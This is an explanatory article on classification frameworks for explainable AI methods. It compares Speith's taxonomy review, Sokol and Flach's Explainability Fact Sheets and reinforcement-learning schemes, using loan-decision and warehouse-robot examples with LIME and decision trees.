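# Classification frameworks for comparing explainable AI methods across surveys

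## Explanation methods and why they are classified

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the behaviour or workings of AI models understandable to people. Its main products are explanation methods. Some are procedures that explain a model, and others are models whose form people can understand. Researchers have proposed hundreds of explanation methods, and surveys sort them into groups. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), the part of the field concerned with agents that learn by trial and error, guided by rewards, has its own surveys.

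Surveys classify the same explanation methods differently. LIME, one of the best-known methods, appears under "surrogate model" in one survey, "explanation by simplification" in another and "feature importance" in a third, as Speith (2022) showed in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*. All three headings fit, because LIME builds a simple stand-in for the model and uses it to derive importance scores. But a reader who wants to know which other methods resemble LIME will get a different answer from each survey.

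A single survey is rarely enough for comparing explanation methods. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) reviewed 30 surveys from 2022 onwards, which together covered more than 100 algorithms. About 82% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than five surveys. Two lesser-known methods will therefore often have no survey in common, and anyone comparing them has to match one survey's categories to another's. Practitioners have the same trouble even within one type of explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project and found 16 different techniques in use for feature attribution alone, which scores how much each input contributed to an output.

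The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, but the boom in research came later. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) connect the boom with a paper from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and with the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018 and prompted discussion of a "right of explanation". Surveys multiplied along with the methods. Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50, and Speith knew of six papers from 2021 alone that presented some form of taxonomy. A later survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), lists several earlier ones that each introduced a new taxonomy. Many papers still propose new methods, including 77% of the 617 XAI papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024.

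### What an explanation method takes in and gives out

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns 28,000 a year, owes 12,000 and has been in her job for one year. She may well have a legal interest in the reasons, because the EU's AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses and Article 86 provides for "clear and meaningful explanations" to the people affected.

If the bank decides with a small decision tree, it needs no separate method to explain the decision. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that an algorithm has learned from past cases. Here the first test is whether debts exceed 40% of income, and the applicant's are 43%. The next test on that branch is whether she has held her job for two years. She has not, so the bank refuses her application. Her path through the tree is the explanation. A clerk can also read the whole tree and work out what would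 happen to any other applicant.

A large neural network has no such path, so the bank needs a separate procedure. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME takes the model, a single case to explain, and a description of that case in terms a person can understand. It returns a short list of those terms, each with a weight.

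The description consists of on-off switches. For a text each switch is a word, and for a picture it is a patch of similar pixels. For the loan the switches could be "high debt", "short time in job" and "low income", all of them on for this applicant. LIME makes many altered copies of the case by turning random switches off, translates each copy back into an input that the network accepts, and records the network's output. (Turning off "high debt" might mean putting in an average applicant's debt.) It then fits a simple model to these results, and copies close to the original count for more in the fit than distant ones. In symbols, the explanation of case $x$ is

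$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\mathrm{argmin}} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the bank's network and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, usually linear ones. Each altered copy has two forms, the switches $z'$ and the full input $z$. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, so the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near the applicant. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. In the original experiments, this penalty was a hard limit on the number of non-zero weights.

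Suppose the network predicts a probability of refusal of 0.85 for the applicant as she is, 0.40 with the debt switch off, 0.70 with the job switch off and 0.75 with the income switch off. If the effects are additive, the fitted weights are 0.45 for debt, 0.15 for the job and 0.10 for income, so debt contributes most to the predicted refusal.

Lists like this can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on posts not used in training. LIME showed that for one post it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. LIME's inventors acknowledge two limits. No linear model will match the network if its behaviour is strongly curved even close to the applicant. Some behaviour also can't be explained by switching features on and off. For example,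 the presence or absence of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to the random draws, whereas Sovrano and colleagues, judging from the later literature, gave it 1 out of 5 for stability.

### The distinctions that most surveys share

Speith compared eleven papers on XAI taxonomies and found three recurring distinctions: when the explanation arises, how much of the model it covers, and which models the method works on. A fourth, the form of the output, is common enough to include with them.

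An **intrinsic** model, which some authors call "ante-hoc", is understandable by its own form, like the bank's small tree. A tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than a network. A **post-hoc** explanation comes from a procedure applied to a model after training, as with LIME. Whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mark this same difference is disputed. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives linear regression as a case that fits both categories. It is a standard intrinsic model, but multiplying each coefficient by the matching feature value and subtracting that feature's average effect gives Shapley values, which most authors classify as a post-hoc method.

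Explanations can be local or global. A local explanation covers one output, such as this applicant's refusal. A global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as how the bank's network treats debt in general. The small tree provides both. LIME is local, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn against treating its explanations as global, because a feature that matters to the model overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. Their companion procedure, SP-LIME, picks a varied set of cases and presents their explanations together to give an impression of the whole model.

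A **model-agnostic** method works on any model because it uses only inputs and outputs. LIME, for example, works by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. A **model-specific** method works only on certain kinds of model, often because it needs their internals. One example is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an input that counted most towards an output. Many saliency maps are computed from gradients, the rates at which a network's output changes with each pixel, so they need a model that has gradients.

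This distinction partly depends on the first. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, treat intrinsic models as model-specific and post-hoc methods as usually model-agnostic. An earlier edition of Molnar's book, in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, defined intrinsic methods as model-specific. The label "model-specific" is therefore redundant for intrinsic methods. It is informative for post-hoc methods because some, such as LIME, are model-agnostic, while others, such as gradient-based saliency maps, are model-specific.

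Explanation methods can be classified by the form of their output. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish visual, textual, rule-based, numerical and mixed explanations. Their example of a textual explanation comes from an image classifier that labels a bird a Brewer Blackbird and adds that it has a white eye and a long pointy black beak. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Interpretation of Food Models* (2025) still uses the same five categories. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, use finer categories, separating decision rules from decision trees, and scores of feature importance from a plain marking of which features matter.

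### Reinforcement learning and its extra questions

A loan model gives one answer per applicant, whereas in reinforcement learning a program called the agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects the next situation.

A warehouse robot with a parcel to deliver reaches a junction. The state is the information the robot has at that moment, which is its position and the fact that the floor of the short aisle is wet. Its possible actions are to enter the short aisle or to go the long way round. The reward is a number that the designers attach to each outcome, for example −1 for every move, +10 for a delivery and −20 for a fall. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule to collect as much reward as possible over time.

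Many algorithms do this by estimating a value $Q(s,a)$. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the expected total of future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Bigr].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. (The $\pi$ is unrelated to the weighting in LIME.) Suppose there is no discount. The long way takes six moves and is safe, so its value is 10 − 6 = 4. The short aisle takes two moves but has a one-in-five risk of a fall at the end, so its value is −2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 2, and the robot goes the long way.

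The numbers 4 and 2 explain the choice in one sense, but a warehouse manager who sees only them will not learn that the wet floor was the reason. In a realistic task, a neural network estimates the values, and nobody can redo the sum by hand.

The four distinctions also apply to reinforcement learning. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) give the saliency map as an example of a local method, which could highlight the wet floor in the robot's state. Their example of a global method is a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate the opaque one, such as a decision tree that copies the robot's policy. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, still calls the split by timing and scope a commonly used taxonomy for XRL.

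Some questions concern neither a single action nor the whole policy, though. A manager might ask why a robot took forty moves to complete a particular delivery. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) treats such a sequence of actions as a separate target of explanation, and reports that researchers in explainable reinforcement learning have not agreed on a taxonomy.

### Trees of categories and attribute schemes

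Authors arrange these distinctions as either a tree or a set of attributes, and the choice affects what a reader can compare. A tree assigns each method to a single place through a series of divisions. Molnar's current chapter uses a tree that divides methods into intrinsic and post-hoc, then post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific, and then only the model-agnostic methods into local and global. An attribute scheme classifies every method on every distinction separately, so each method has a row of values. The earlier edition of Molnar's book presented its distinctions separately in this way.

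| Method | Timing | Scope | Works on | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree that decides on loans | intrinsic | local and global | specific model | rules |
| LIME | post-hoc | local | any model | numerical |
| Saliency map from gradients | post-hoc | local | specific models | visual |
| Decision tree that imitates a robot's policy | post-hoc | global | any model | rules |

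Molnar's tree separates LIME and the saliency map at the second fork. The saliency map never reaches the fork between local and global methods, so the tree does not record that both methods explain single outputs, but the rows of the table do. The rows also show two decision trees with different values, because one makes the decisions and the other only imitates the model that makes them. Sovrano and colleagues had to make the same distinction when they excluded trees that predict directly and kept trees that act as surrogates.

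Librarians faced the choice between a tree and a set of attributes, which they call facets, long before XAI existed. *The role of classification in knowledge representation* (Kwasnik, 1999) lists several advantages of facets, including that they do not require complete knowledge of the material. This suits XAI, where most papers introduce a new method. The advantage of a tree is that a newcomer can take it in at a glance and it can serve as a survey's table of contents.

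Both arrangements work best when the categories are mutually exclusive, meaning no method belongs to more than one, and exhaustive, meaning every method belongs to at least one. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) require both in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, which defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions $D_1, \dots, D_n$, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. These dimensions and characteristics are the attributes and values of an attribute scheme.

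XAI taxonomies often have categories that overlap or don't cover every method. Puiutta and Veith sort 15 explainable reinforcement learning methods into a grid of intrinsic or post-hoc against global or local, and three of the 15 appear as both global and local. Two of those three use a kind of decision tree, and a tree that imitates a policy does give both an overview and a path for each action. The simplest fix is to replace the attribute with two yes-or-no attributes, "explains single outputs" and "explains the whole model". Vilone and Longo instead use the value "mixed" for a method that combines formats, such as text and a heat map, but two "mixed" methods may have no format in common. Nauta and colleagues allow the overlap and say so. An explanation that covers a group of similar applicants is neither local nor global in the strict sense, so some authors have added a middle value, "cohort".

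Taxonomies in other fields have similar problems. In *An update for taxonomy designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2022) examined 160 papers that built a taxonomy in information systems research. Only 48% made clear whether their categories were mutually exclusive, and 37% whether they were exhaustive. When a survey doesn't say whether its categories are mutually exclusive, a missing label is hard to interpret. If LIME is listed under "surrogate model" but not under "feature importance", the survey's author may have decided that the second label does not apply, or may have stopped at the first one that did.

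## General schemes for describing an explanation method

A missing label is easier to interpret when the reader knows what kind of property a survey sorts by. Speith found four approaches in the eleven papers he reviewed. One paper sorts methods mainly by how they work, and another mainly by what they produce. Five sort by separate conceptual attributes, and the remaining four combine all of these approaches.

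### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Functioning-based taxonomies group methods by how they get information out of a model. Speith's version has five categories. Local perturbation covers LIME and other methods that alter the input. Methods that leverage structure use a model's internals, as gradient-based saliency maps do. Meta-explanation combines explanations from several other methods. Architecture modification simplifies the model itself, for example by swapping one type of network layer for another. The fifth category covers methods that extract examples, such as typical cases from the training data. Speith recommends this approach to people who want to invent explanation methods, because it shows them which principles others have already tried. He concedes that "functioning" is hard to define precisely.

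A taxonomy based on results has only three categories: feature importance, surrogate models and examples. It suits people who are choosing a method for an application, since they usually know what their users can understand. A bank customer can read a list of important features or look at a similar applicant's case, but a surrogate model is more useful to someone who knows how to probe it.

Knowing how an explanation method works isn't enough to tell what it produces, or the reverse. Perturbing the inputs can lead to importance scores or to a surrogate model, and a surrogate model can come from perturbation or from a model's internals. Speith concludes that a proper classification needs to cover both how a method works and what it produces.

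The conceptual approach describes a method separately by its timing, its scope, and the models it works on, and often by further attributes such as output format. Speith thinks it gives the most reliable overview of the field. It is also easy to extend, because adding an attribute does not change the existing ones. Its weakness is that the core attributes are technical. A psychologist cannot tell from "post-hoc, local, model-agnostic" whether an explanation suits the way people come to understand things. Some authors have tried to link the attributes to people's needs. Langer and colleagues, one of the teams Speith reviews, suggest that local explanations matter more to a person affected by a decision than to a regulator, who is concerned with discrimination in general.

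Mixed taxonomies are trees with the same first two divisions as Molnar's, but their last level has four headings: explanation by simplification (building a surrogate model), feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith considers this approach the best for newcomers because it brings the most important distinctions together and the papers that use it cover many methods. He also warns readers to treat it with caution.

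The bottom row of the tree mixes categories that can overlap. "Local" describes an explanation's scope and "visual" its output format, so a method can be both, either or neither, but placing the headings side by side suggests that they are alternatives. LIME fits all four headings, because its software also draws the scores for a single case as a chart. If a survey lists LIME only under "feature relevance", a reader who looks under "local explanation" for a way to explain one loan refusal won't find it. A reader who finds a saliency map under "visual explanation" may conclude that it isn't local, though it usually is.

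Four yes-or-no attributes can distinguish 16 kinds of method, whereas four exclusive headings can distinguish only four. Two of the mixed taxonomies lose even more information, because their model-specific branches have no visual or local headings. Speith sees no basis for this omission, since gradient-based methods often explain a single output with a heat map. Minh and colleagues are the only ones, across the four mixed papers, to acknowledge that some methods belong under several headings. Speith's recommendation to newcomers is therefore risky, because they are the readers least likely to notice the overlap. Speith keeps scope and format separate in his own combined taxonomy.

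### The Explainability Fact Sheets

Of the five conceptual papers, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) takes the attribute approach much further than the rest. It collects the properties that other researchers had demanded of explanations or had tacitly used to judge them, merges duplicates that went by different names, and arranges the result as a form with 36 attributes under five dimensions. Anyone who knows a method or its code can fill in the form for it. The headings are always the same, as on nutrition labels, so a reader who has learned to use one form can use them all. Designers can also work through a blank form while developing a new method.

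The functional dimension concerns whether a method can do a given job at all, and Sokol and Flach imagine an engineer using it as a checklist. Its nine attributes are timing, scope, the models a method works on, the kind of learning, the type of problem, the target, the computation required, the types of input feature, and any caveats. Scope includes the middle value "cohort". The attribute for models includes "model class-specific", which falls between model-agnostic and model-specific and describes a method that works on one family, such as linear models.

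Ten operational attributes describe how people will use the method and what they need to know beforehand. One is the family of explanation, which can be an association between inputs and output, a contrast with some other case, or a causal mechanism. Others cover the medium, the intended audience, the purpose, and whether users can interact with the explanation or only look at it. Sokol and Flach also want the sheet to include a warning when an explanation looks causal but isn't, and to state whether making the system explainable reduces its accuracy.

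The eleven usability attributes take the viewpoint of the person who receives the explanation. Two of them together make up fidelity. Soundness is how truthful an explanation is to the model, and completeness is how far it holds beyond the case that prompted it. Completeness can be a number, the support of an explanation $e$:

$$\mathrm{support}(e) = \frac{\text{number of cases to which } e \text{ applies}}{\text{number of cases in the data set}} .$$

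Most of the other usability attributes come from social science. People tend to prefer explanations that are short and fit what they already believe, but also contain something unexpected. They also tend to prefer recent causes. Suppose an applicant with three loans is refused a fourth, but could get it by paying off any one of the three. Each existing loan explains the refusal equally well, but people find the latest one the most natural reason.

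The four safety attributes are how much an explanation leaks about the model or its training data, how someone could misuse the explanation, whether it stays the same when it should, and whether it comes with an indication of how reliable it is. The validation dimension has two attributes, user studies and synthetic experiments. In a user study, researchers might compare a method's explanations of X-rays with doctors' explanations, or ask lay people to do a simpler version of the task. A synthetic experiment has no participants and uses a substitute measure, such as the depth of a decision tree.

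How an entry is filled in depends on the attribute. Scope can be picked from a list. Computational complexity needs a formula or a measurement, and Sokol and Flach suggest, for example, the average time over 1,000 runs on a stated machine. Whether an explanation is coherent with its reader's beliefs may have no single correct answer, so that entry has to be a short argument. Only part of the form is therefore an attribute scheme in the strict sense, with a fixed set of values for each attribute, and the rest is closer to a structured review.

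### LIME and a decision tree on the same form

Sokol and Flach published a complete sheet for LIME. The table condenses some of its entries and describes the bank's small decision tree using the same attributes. The tree's target and scope come from Sokol's course slides *Decision Trees*, and most of its other entries follow from Sokol and Flach's definitions.

| Attribute | LIME | The bank's small decision tree |
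|---|---|---|
| Target | predictions only | predictions, regions of the model, or the whole model |
| Scope | local | local, cohort and global |
| Works on | any model | the tree itself |
| Timing | post-hoc | intrinsic |
| Cost in accuracy | none | possible, because the tree also has to make the decisions |
| Soundness | error of the local model, to be measured in three places | does not apply |
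| Completeness | none beyond the single case | holds for every applicant on the same path |
| Actionability | importance of each factor, but not the change needed | exact thresholds |
| Information leakage | little, though the binning of values can reveal something about the data | exact thresholds |
| Invariance | may change from run to run | fixed for a given tree, but may change after retraining |
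| Validation | three user studies and three experiments with simulated users | depth and width of the tree, as a substitute measure |

The first four rows contain little that an ordinary survey would leave out, but the soundness row is more informative. The tree's path is the actual decision procedure, so the explanation cannot differ from the model. LIME's explanation can differ from the model, but its entry contains no number. Sokol and Flach instead prescribe three measurements of the average squared difference between the simple model and the original: around the case, around the nearest point where the decision would change, and over the whole data set. The results depend on the bank's network and data, so they cannot be included in a general sheet about LIME.

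Both methods are labelled "local" and can explain why this applicant was refused, but they differ in completeness. Suppose 60 of the bank's 1,000 past applicants followed the same path through the tree. That path explains all 60 refusals, so its support is 0.06. LIME's weights explain only this applicant's refusal, and the bank would need to run LIME again for each of the others.

The actionability and leakage rows have to be read together, because the tree's thresholds are a strength in one and a weakness in the other. From the tree, the applicant can work out that repaying 800 of her 12,000 in debts would bring them down to the 40% limit. She can't work out how much to repay from LIME's weight of 0.45 for debt. But an applicant who knows the exact limit can adjust the figures on the form to get past it. In another set of slides, *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, Sokol has an auditor ask why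 a customer who has seen a threshold wouldn't "round up" their income next time.

The two methods have different problems with invariance. Sokol and Flach distinguish stability, meaning the same explanation for the same case and model, from consistency, meaning similar explanations for similar cases or after the model has been retrained. LIME can be unstable because it fits its simple model to random samples. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but a different seed might give different weights. In 2020, Sokol and Flach knew of no study of LIME's consistency. The tree is perfectly stable, but it may give the same applicant a different reason after retraining. Its training algorithm picks one split at a time without looking ahead, which Sokol notes can make the tree's structure unstable.

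The full LIME sheet also shows what the method lacks. In nine of the eleven usability entries, Sokol and Flach record that LIME doesn't have the property, has it only in a limited form, or falls outside its scope. For instance, LIME doesn't account for the order of events or what its reader already knows. A scheme with four attributes has no place to record these limitations.

Sokol and Flach attach no weights to the attributes, so these rows don't add up to a score. They report disagreement even about the two fidelity attributes, soundness and completeness. Kulesza and colleagues found that completeness should come first when a designer can't have both, while Eiband and colleagues held that this depends on the application. The bank's choice between LIME and the tree still depends on whether it cares most about keeping an accurate network, helping refused applicants or preventing fraud.

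### A method in theory and in code

Different programs can implement the same explanation method in different ways, and an implementation may lose a property that the method has in theory. Sokol and Flach therefore ask whoever fills in a sheet to mark whether each part concerns the theoretical algorithm, a particular implementation, or both.

Their LIME sheet gives several reasons for this. In theory, LIME works on any model. But the official software fits a linear regression to the model's outputs, so it needs probabilities to explain a classifier. If the bank's network returned only "accept" or "refuse", the software couldn't explain it, although "model-agnostic" would still correctly describe LIME in theory.

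A less visible difference arises with tables of data. By default, the official software first sorts each number into a bin, so the applicant's income of 28,000 might become "between 20,000 and 35,000". It then creates altered copies of her case in terms of these bins. Because the network takes actual numbers as input, the software draws a random income from within the bin, so a copy that keeps her income bin might have an income of 21,000 or 34,000. This adds a second source of randomness and spreads the copies more widely than "local" suggests, although the weighting by distance partly corrects for that spread.

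For images, the software needs a rule for switching a patch off. Sokol and Flach's *LIMEtree* (2020) tests this choice. An image classifier gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. Sokol and Flach then hid everything except the patch that LIME had ranked as most important. When they filled each hidden patch with its own average colour, as LIME does, the probability was 77%. When they filled the hidden patches with black, it dropped to 9%, below the probability of "Siberian husky". One reason is that patches of average colour can leave the outlines of objects visible, so the classifier can still use them. Someone who saw only the first result would think that the one patch was nearly sufficient for the classification. Both versions would have the same entries for timing, scope and applicable models.

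Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different outcome, can lose properties in the same way. In *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, Sokol goes through the form with the example of a loan applicant who would have succeeded if she had been ten years younger. He marks counterfactuals as sound, short, actionable, interactive and open to personalisation, but not as complete. However, the applicant can't become younger, and counterfactuals are actionable only if the program restricts itself to things she can change, such as her number of loans. They are interactive only if the program lets her ask about an alternative of her own choosing, and Sokol and Flach observe that many implementations don't allow this. A sheet for counterfactuals in general would therefore overstate the properties of many programs that produce them.

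### Precision against overview

Speith's main objection to the Fact Sheets is that nobody can keep track of more than 30 attributes, so the overview that a taxonomy should provide is lost. Timing, scope and applicability give only six groups, since an intrinsic model is always model-specific. A survey of a hundred methods would then have about 17 per group, which is manageable. On the Fact Sheets, six functional attributes have short lists of values. Learning has four values, and problem type, target, scope, applicable models and timing have three each. These six alone give $4 \times 3^5 = 972$ combinations, before the other 30 attributes are counted. Methods do cluster, because much of the literature explains the predictions of supervised models, but many would still be in a group of their own, so readers couldn't use the groups to see which other methods are similar to them.

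Some of the 36 attributes also overlap. LIME's static output appears under both the operational and usability dimensions. A method that can't adapt to its reader also fails on coherence and novelty, since both require some knowledge of what the reader believes. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that some attributes look very similar, but they defend the repetition by arguing that a property may be technical in one dimension and a matter of human perception in another. They also wanted the same form to suit both intrinsic models and separate explanation procedures.

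They reply to the complaint about length that nobody has to read or complete the whole form. Sokol's slides show how this might work for a music service that wants to explain its song recommendations, where an engineer and an auditor would each need only a few rows. The engineer would check whether the method is fast enough, whether listeners without technical knowledge can follow it, and whether it can deliver a single short piece of text. The auditor would check whether the explanation is sound, stays the same over time, and reveals sensitive information.

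This works well for a reader who already has a method in mind, but less well for someone who wants to find out which methods exist, who would need many completed sheets and a way to sort them by a chosen attribute. Speith proposes a searchable database to meet this need. The number of attributes would then matter much less, since each reader could build a small taxonomy from the few that interest them.

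Sokol and Flach admit that completing an exhaustive sheet takes a lot of time and labour, and they hoped that the research community would share the work. For teaching, Sokol uses a much shorter description of decision trees, with nine rows, most of them from the functional dimension and none on safety or validation. That is enough to introduce a method, but it leaves out the rows on leakage and invariance, which would show the tree's practical weaknesses.

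### Who has used the Fact Sheets

Sokol and Flach planned a public website where others could submit sheets. They intended to follow the LIME sheet with one for an influential counterfactual method, and they suggested that standards bodies such as IEEE might build on their list. Since then, other researchers seem to have used the Fact Sheets more as a source of attributes than as a form to fill in. Researchers still cite them, for example in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations.

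The clearest case of reuse is *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021), a collaboration between the University of Antwerp and the insurer AXA, which based its "ID card" on the Fact Sheets and a similar framework by Hall and colleagues. Vermeire and colleagues objected that the existing forms mix properties of a method with the needs of its users. Privacy, for example, might mean hiding the model, other customers' records or particular features. A general entry on privacy is too vague to show whether a method meets a given company's needs, and an entry written for one company doesn't help another.

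Vermeire and colleagues split the form into two cards. The ID card lists 24 properties of the method, including familiar ones such as target, scope and timing, as well as stability and the size of the explanation. The other card records the needs of the people involved and comes with a questionnaire for identifying them. One question is whether an approximation is acceptable, "meaning that the explanation might not be completely truthful to the model". An expert then compares the two cards for each project, because Vermeire and colleagues found no general rule for matching needs to properties. In 2021 they were still interviewing users and had not yet completed cards for the most common methods.

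The more recent *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) takes its format from IEEE P7001, a standard on transparency. The one-page scoresheet describes a whole system instead of a method, so it includes whether outsiders can see the source code and speak to the developers. The person filling it in rates the reliability of the explanations as low or high and lists the steps taken to ensure it. They also tick which of eleven types of question the system can answer. One is "how to be?", which for the loan applicant means what she would have to change to be accepted. The bank could tick that box if it used the small tree, but LIME's weights alone would hardly justify it.

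Some later forms cover narrower or related subjects. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration designed a card for medical imaging that adds measured scores to a description of the explanation method. They drew on a set of clinical guidelines and a software toolkit for testing explanations. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) uses a five-dimension form to describe tests of AI systems, such as the image benchmark ImageNet.

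## Schemes made for reinforcement learning

The schemes in Speith's review and the Explainability Fact Sheets mostly describe methods that explain predictions. Researchers can extend them to reinforcement learning by treating the agent's state as the input and its action as the label. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes many methods in these terms. LIME, for example, could explain why the warehouse robot went the long way round at the junction, probably giving the largest weight to "wet floor". The manager would learn which fact mattered most, but not what was likely to happen in the short aisle.

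### Why one action has several explanations

There are at least four good explanations for why the robot went the long way. The floor of the short aisle is wet (present state), the robot fell in wet aisles many times during training (past experience), and the short aisle carries a one-in-five risk of losing 20 points (future reward). If the robot also had a second parcel to collect, the long way might be the first leg of a plan that passes it. A scheme designed for classifiers labels all four explanations "local" because each explains a single action.

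Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, traces the difficulty to two differences from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Those examples are independent of each other, and the feedback on each answer is immediate. The robot's choice at the junction, however, determines which state it meets next, and the reward for the delivery arrives several moves later. Bekkemoen concludes that understanding an agent also requires understanding the consequences of its actions, the objective that its rewards create, and the effects of a change in its environment.

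Changes in the environment are easy to overlook. Suppose new flooring cuts the risk of a fall from one in five to one in twenty. The short aisle is now worth −2 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.5 points, compared with 4 for the long way, but a robot trained on the old floor will still go the long way. LIME's explanation would not change. If the explanation included the fall rate the robot learned in training, the manager could see that the robot's training was out of date.

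Researchers usually write a problem like the robot's as a Markov decision process (MDP), $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A classifier's inputs and labels correspond to $S$ and $A$, but it has nothing that corresponds to $P$, $R$ or $\gamma$. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore object that general XAI taxonomies ignore important components such as the reward and the policy, and so can't cover all the methods in the field.

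Even an intrinsic model explains less in reinforcement learning than it does in the loan example, where the path through the tree was the whole reason for the refusal. A tree that controls the robot might contain the rule "if the floor is wet, go the long way", which is part of the policy but includes nothing about falls. As Bekkemoen points out, a policy in an MDP needs only the current state to pick an action, so inspecting the policy doesn't reveal the consequences that made the action worth learning.

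### Scope and timing as a grid

Puiutta and Veith's survey, the earliest that Bekkemoen knows of, nevertheless keeps the general attributes, sorting methods only by timing (intrinsic or post-hoc) and scope (global or local). They found their 15 methods by searching Google Scholar for papers from 2010 to 2020, and did not aim to be exhaustive.

The grid has two methods in the intrinsic and global cell, one in intrinsic and local, eight in post-hoc and global, and seven in post-hoc and local. (The total is 18 because three methods appear twice.) Puiutta and Veith infer from the small number of intrinsic methods that simplifying a complex model is easier than building a simple one that can do the task. Fifteen selected papers are weak evidence for that, and the counts in larger surveys are mixed. Bekkemoen counts 112 post-hoc studies out of 189, but among methods that put the policy into a readable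 form, Saulières finds 54 that learn such a policy directly and only 34 that imitate an opaque one.

The grid gives the same two labels, post-hoc and local, to methods that produce different kinds of explanation. Linear model U-trees imitate an agent's value estimates with a decision tree that has a linear formula in each leaf, and they rank features of the present state by influence. In Mountain Car, a test problem about getting a car up a hill, they gave the car's velocity an influence of 377 and its position an influence of 171. A method by Madumal and colleagues instead uses a diagram of causes and effects to describe a chain of future events. When an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II built a supply depot instead of barracks, the method could generate the explanation that more depots would eventually lead to more destroyed enemy units and buildings.

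The grid also omits the property that Puiutta and Veith care about most. They complain that researchers neglect the people who receive explanations. Only five of the methods they reviewed came with a test of whether non-experts found them satisfying or useful, and only three of those five offered contrastive explanations, which give the reason the agent chose one action rather than another. A reader can't identify those three by scope and timing alone. The grid's advantage is that it uses the same terms as surveys of classifiers, so anyone who knows where LIME belongs can compare LIME with a method for agents.

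### Time steps, chance and the number of agents

*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) keeps scope and timing and adds four attributes: the time horizon of the explanation, whether the environment is deterministic or stochastic, whether the policy is deterministic or stochastic, and whether there is one agent or several. Each of the six attributes has two main values.

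The main division is by time horizon. A reactive explanation refers only to the immediate moment, while a proactive one includes longer-term consequences. If someone asks why a self-driving car stopped, the reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it, and the proactive explanation is that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian, who might have died. Krajna and colleagues note that a listener with experience of traffic can work out the proactive explanation from the reactive one. This is much harder in chess or Go, because the point of a move may become clear only many moves later. The distinction therefore matters most for tasks in which the listener can't work out the consequences.

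The attributes for the environment and the policy record whether each is stochastic or deterministic. The robot's environment is stochastic because entering the wet aisle only sometimes leads to a fall. Its policy is deterministic if it always goes the long way in this state. If it went the long way nine times out of ten, the policy would be stochastic. A manager who then asked why it had taken the short aisle this morning might be asking about a random draw. A method could explain the nine-to-one odds, but no feature of the state would explain that particular choice.

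When there are several robots, each one's best action depends on what the others do, so explaining one robot's detour may require mentioning another robot that is blocking an aisle. Krajna and colleagues label eight of their 28 works as multi-agent. This entry is useful because Milani and colleagues and Bekkemoen both excluded multi-agent methods from their surveys.

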